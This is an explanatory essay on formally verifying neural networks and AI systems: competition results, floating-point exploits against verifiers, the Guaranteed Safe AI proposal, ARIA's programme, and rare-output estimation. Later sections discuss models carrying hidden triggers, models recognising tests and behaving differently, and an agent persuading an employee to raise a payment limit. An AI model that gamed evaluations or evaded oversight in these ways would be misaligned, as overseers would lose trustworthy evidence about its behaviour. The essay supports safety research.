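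The ACAS Xu networks are now one of the smaller benchmarks in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The 2026 main track had 3,373 problems, and for each one the tools had to prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

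The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The competition included only 18 problems for it, some of which allowed just one pixel to change. Much smaller networks can also be hard to verify. When researchers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six image classifiers, it failed to settle 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds each. The competition also included two image classifiers that were transformers, the kind of network behind language models. Their makers limited them to about 70,000 parameters each because transformers are hard to verify, whereas large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters.

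Most of these tools give a verdict without a proof that a separate checker could verify, so their results provide less assurance than the machine-checked proofs discussed so far. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, NeuralSAT 94 times, and one new tool 955 times because of a late bug. The real number of errors may be higher, because the right answer is usually unknown in advance. If a tool wrongly reports that a property holds, the organisers find out only when another tool produces a counterexample.

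The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems without a recorded error. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, mostly with the model Opus 4.8.

### From one piece of advice to a whole encounter

Suppose a tool has proved that a collision-avoidance network always advises a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and within 1,500 metres. At a closing speed of 300 metres per second, the two aircraft will meet within five seconds. If the turn takes eight seconds to move the aircraft out of the way, they will collide even though the network gave the advice it was proved to give. The network could also advise left one second and right the next, which would satisfy the theorem but leave the aircraft flying almost straight ahead.

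In Jackson's terms, the property of the network is the specification, S, and avoiding a collision is the requirement, R. Deriving R from S requires E, a description of how both aircraft move, how quickly they respond and how accurate the sensors are. A closed-loop analysis includes this description. It starts with a set of possible positions, works out all the advice the network could give there, calculates where the aircraft could be a moment later, and repeats. Any overestimate carries over to the next step, so the calculated set of positions can grow until it includes a collision that could not happen. Some competition tools, such as CORA, can do this analysis, but most of the competition's problems concern a network on its own.

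One benchmark does include motion. The task is to determine whether a controller will stabilise a small drone, but a second neural network, trained to approximate the equations of flight, simulates the drone's motion. Another benchmark tests a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. In the benchmark, a second network generates these images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof therefore covers only the images this second network can generate, and a real camera may produce others.

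### Certified results that rounding broke

Many verification tools treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round after almost every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these small errors to defeat a verifier called MIPVerify. They worked with networks that classify small images, and searched for failures in three steps:

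1. They darkened an ordinary image until the verifier could only just certify that no permitted change would alter its label.
2. Among the permitted changes, they used the verifier to find one that brought the network very close to choosing a different label.
3. They added random changes of about one part in five million until rounding errors tipped the result.

The final image was inside the certified region, but the running network gave it a different label. Jia and Rinard found such images for several standard ways of running the same network on CPUs and GPUs, each with different rounding errors. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) later reported certification failures for unaltered test images, showing that the image did not need to be darkened first.

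A random input would very rarely land so close to a boundary, so rounding probably adds little to the failure rate in ordinary use, but an attacker can search for such inputs. Jia and Rinard conclude that a verifier has to account for the rounding in both its own calculations and the network's. Some tools now do. PyRAT's developers, for example, describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. The competition tightened its rules in 2026, so a counterexample that works only within a rounding tolerance no longer counts as evidence against a tool that reported a proof.

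### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose closing the gap between outputs and outcomes for AI systems in general. They want developers to equip a system with three things:

- **A world model** that describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- **A safety specification** that defines which effects are acceptable.
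- **A verifier** that shows how far the system meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee does not have to be a proof that nothing can go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10, and these are some of the levels:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 4 | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 6 | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
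| 8 | Sampling with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They regard only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. Even at level 10, the guarantee is about the world model, so they suggest a way to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, the system should meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

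The tank's inequality also applies over time. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each second. The guaranteed probability of safety is then about 92 percent over a day (86,400 seconds) and practically zero over a year. The system may be much safer than these figures suggest, since most errors in a model do no harm, but a year-long guarantee would need a far smaller ε.

The world model can be vague as long as it leaves nothing out. The tank model, for example, allowed any pattern of inflow up to 5 per step rather than predicting one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people similarly, with a set of possible behaviours for each person, and requiring the system to be safe for all of them.

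### Objections about people, biology and harm

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues that proofs concern symbols, while the AI threats people worry about most involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model well enough. He says predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body. Harm is also hard to define. A genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people, so a ban on misinformation has no obvious formal version. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly said in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that the proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

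Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a useful model has to be accurate but doesn't have to be exact. She argues that ruling out infection by a virus doesn't require simulating a body. It would be enough to check every protein in the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. This check is conservative, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann concedes that the wider system of defences she builds on this idea is beyond current capabilities. The check covers only one route to harm, since a DNA sequence could instead code for a toxin or for a virus that attacks crops.

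Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggested a simpler specification in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and a DNA synthesis machine would make only those sequences. Engineers could realistically prove this about the machine's software. The board would judge whether the listed sequences are safe, so the difficult biology would be part of validation.

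Ammann also concedes that the approach doesn't seem promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. She expects it to suit areas with well-understood science, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

One critic replied in the comments that it was "risible" to claim that anyone could build cautious models that are still informative enough to be useful. This seems to be the main point in dispute. The assumption that people may respond to a message in any way at all is certain to hold, but under it no chatbot message could be proved harmless, since someone might respond to any message with violence. A narrower assumption would allow more proofs, but real people might violate it. For the tank, engineers can choose an assumption between these extremes by measuring the largest possible inflow, but nobody has a comparable measurement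 for human reactions.

Ammann recommends monitoring a system while it runs, which is useful when a guarantee rests on assumptions that a monitor can check. The same critic's objection, that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, applies only to a guarantee about the world. Ammann describes an arrangement in which a monitored system hands over to a simpler backup controller. The verifier then only has to show that, for the next couple of steps, the backup could still bring the system to safety, which is much easier than proving that the main controller is safe indefinitely.

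### What became of Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme to test these ideas. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists a budget of £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to develop AI that could work with the three components, demonstrate it in areas such as energy and supply chains, and build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

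ARIA has since changed much of this plan. It had set aside £18 million for a team to develop the machine learning, but Dalrymple came to think the programme would probably select nobody. In an interview with ARIA (2025), he said he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon without special funding. ARIA moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. By May 2026, Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of that month, she adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

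The programme also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the first-round projects were to continue. Its applied work now focuses on cybersecurity. A funding call that closed in July 2026 invited teams to build and verify security-critical components, or to attack them.

These changes leave the objections about people and biology largely untested. Formal methods already worked best in software, so success there would not show that anyone can model an epidemic or a conversation. AI has become very good at writing proofs, which helps with the verifier. But according to the thesis itself, as proofs multiply, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit.

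### A bound from competing theories

Another approach is to estimate the probability of harm before each action. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, and several colleagues derived bounds for a guard program that makes this estimate by comparing theories about the world.

Suppose the guard has two theories about a proposed action. One puts the chance of harm at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 3 in 10. The evidence so far gives the first theory a probability of 98 percent and the second 2 percent. The average chance of harm is:

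0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.3 ≈ 0.007

If the second theory is true, the chance of harm is more than 40 times this average. A more cautious guard uses the highest chance of harm under any theory that is still plausible, here 0.3, and refuses the action.

The guard needs a rule for when to discard a theory as implausible. If the true theory starts with probability π, the chance that its probability ever falls below δ × π as evidence comes in is at most δ. With π at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the guard can discard any theory whose probability falls below 0.005, with at most a 5 percent chance of ever discarding the true one. The second theory, at 0.02, stays. If later evidence takes it below 0.005, the bound drops to 0.001 and the guard may allow the action.

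This works even if each observation depends on earlier ones. But the true theory has to be among those the guard considers, which is the same problem as the tank's forgotten pipe. If the true theory's starting probability could be as low as one in a million, the guard has to keep every theory with a probability above 5 in 100 million, and some of those will probably predict disaster whatever the action. The guard also needs a definition of harm, and it has to calculate the probabilities accurately across an enormous number of theories. Bengio and colleagues left open the problem of turning this theoretical result into a practical guard.

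### Estimating rare outputs of language models

If a language model gives a dangerous answer once in a billion requests, a few thousand tests will almost certainly miss it, but a service that handles a billion requests a day will produce about one such answer daily. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate probabilities that are too small to measure by ordinary sampling.

One method is importance sampling, which looks for the inputs that cause the rare output and then corrects for having looked for them. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one particular five-digit code. With random codes, that happens once in 100,000 prompts. A tester who has some idea of the code might pick the right digit half the time in each position, and would then hit the full code once in 32 attempts. Each hit counts for only 32/100,000, because the tester has made hits that much more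 common. Ten hits in 320 attempts give an estimate of:

10/320 × 32/100,000 = 1/100,000

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with extrapolation. Extrapolation fits a statistical distribution to a model's internal values on ordinary inputs and estimates how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce the rare output. They used small language models, with single words or word fragments as the rare outputs, so that they could check the estimates by brute force. Importance sampling did best on average. For two of the models, its two versions had average error scores between 2.2 and 3.3, compared with 3.8 and 4.9 for the best form of extrapolation, and 6.5 and 6.9 for guessing the same probability every time. But the ranking varied with the type of text. On text in capitals, one version of importance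 sampling scored 6.6 for one model, while extrapolation scored 4.1.

A successor, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), points out that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so its estimate drops to zero. In the example, a tester with no idea of the code would probably report that the model never misbehaves. Extrapolation tends to overestimate rare events instead. The 2026 method expresses one tiny probability as a product of larger ones. If one input in ten brings the model somewhat closer to the rare output, one in ten of those brings it closer still, and so on for nine stages, the final probability is one in a billion, but each stage is common enough to measure. The method needs a score that shows when the model is getting closer. A secret code may provide no such score, because a prompt with four correct digits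 can look as harmless as one with none.

That is a practical concern, because Dalrymple and colleagues cite work showing that someone could give a model a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. These methods only estimate the probability, and the estimates can be too low, so none of them guarantees an upper limit.

In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues extrapolated over the number of requests instead. They measured each test prompt's chance of producing a given bad behaviour, even if it had not yet done so, and found that the highest chance rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. In a simplified example, the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10 million prompts will produce it about one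 time in ten. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same kind of source as the test prompts, so it would not cover users who learn from one another how to get round a model's safeguards.

### When a model suspects a test

Any failure rate from testing assumes that the tests resemble real use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, whose test record may become a poor guide if other drivers get used to them and start driving more aggressively around them. A language model can also behave differently because it is being tested, since training can teach it to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Conventional software does this only if someone writes code to recognise the test, as Volkswagen's engineers did for diesel emissions. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that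 a system could subvert its evaluation by detecting features that only the test environment has.

Suppose a model passes all 3,000 tests in an evaluation, but in 95 percent of them it detects signs that it is being tested. If the tests were representative of real use, this result would support a failure probability below about 1 in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence. But if the model never fails when it detects such signs, and rarely detects them in real use, only the other 150 tests are informative, and they support a limit of about 1 in 50. Reaching 1 in 1,000 again would take about 60,000 tests without a failure.

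This calculation is pessimistic, because a model can suspect a test without being sure of it, and may behave the same way regardless. The tests could also still be representative if the model were just as suspicious in real use. But the calculation could instead be too optimistic, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, and the 150 cases where it showed no suspicion may be unusual in other ways. To interpret the result, testers would need to know how often the model has the same suspicion in real use and how that changes its behaviour. They couldn't learn either from more tests of the same kind, but they could replay real requests or check samples of the model's work in service.

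A proof about a network's outputs avoids this problem because it covers every input in the region, including any that the network would treat as a test. But no one can yet prove such a result about the general behaviour of a large language model.

### Proving the software around a model

It is much easier to prove something about the ordinary software through which a model acts. Suppose an AI agent can make payments only through a small program that rejects any payment above £500. Engineers could prove that, whatever text the model produces, the program never sends a larger payment.

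The proof makes the most cautious assumption possible, that the model might output anything. It therefore holds for a model of any size, and it still holds if the model is retrained, has a hidden trigger or behaves differently when its inputs look like a test. Engineers already have experience with this kind of protection. Ammann's thesis cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter with a crew.

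A statement such as "the AI agent runs on formally verified software" could easily mislead people, though. The theorem about payments doesn't establish that the agent pays the right supplier, and an agent that sent £500 to a fraudster 200 times would lose £100,000 without violating it. A daily limit would reduce the loss, but the payment program still couldn't tell a genuine invoice from a convincing fake. The agent might also persuade an employee to raise the limit or make a larger payment another way. Engineers could also prove that the code running the model does every multiplication correctly, but this would only show that the computer correctly calculates the trained model's output, even when that output is a decision to pay the fraudster.
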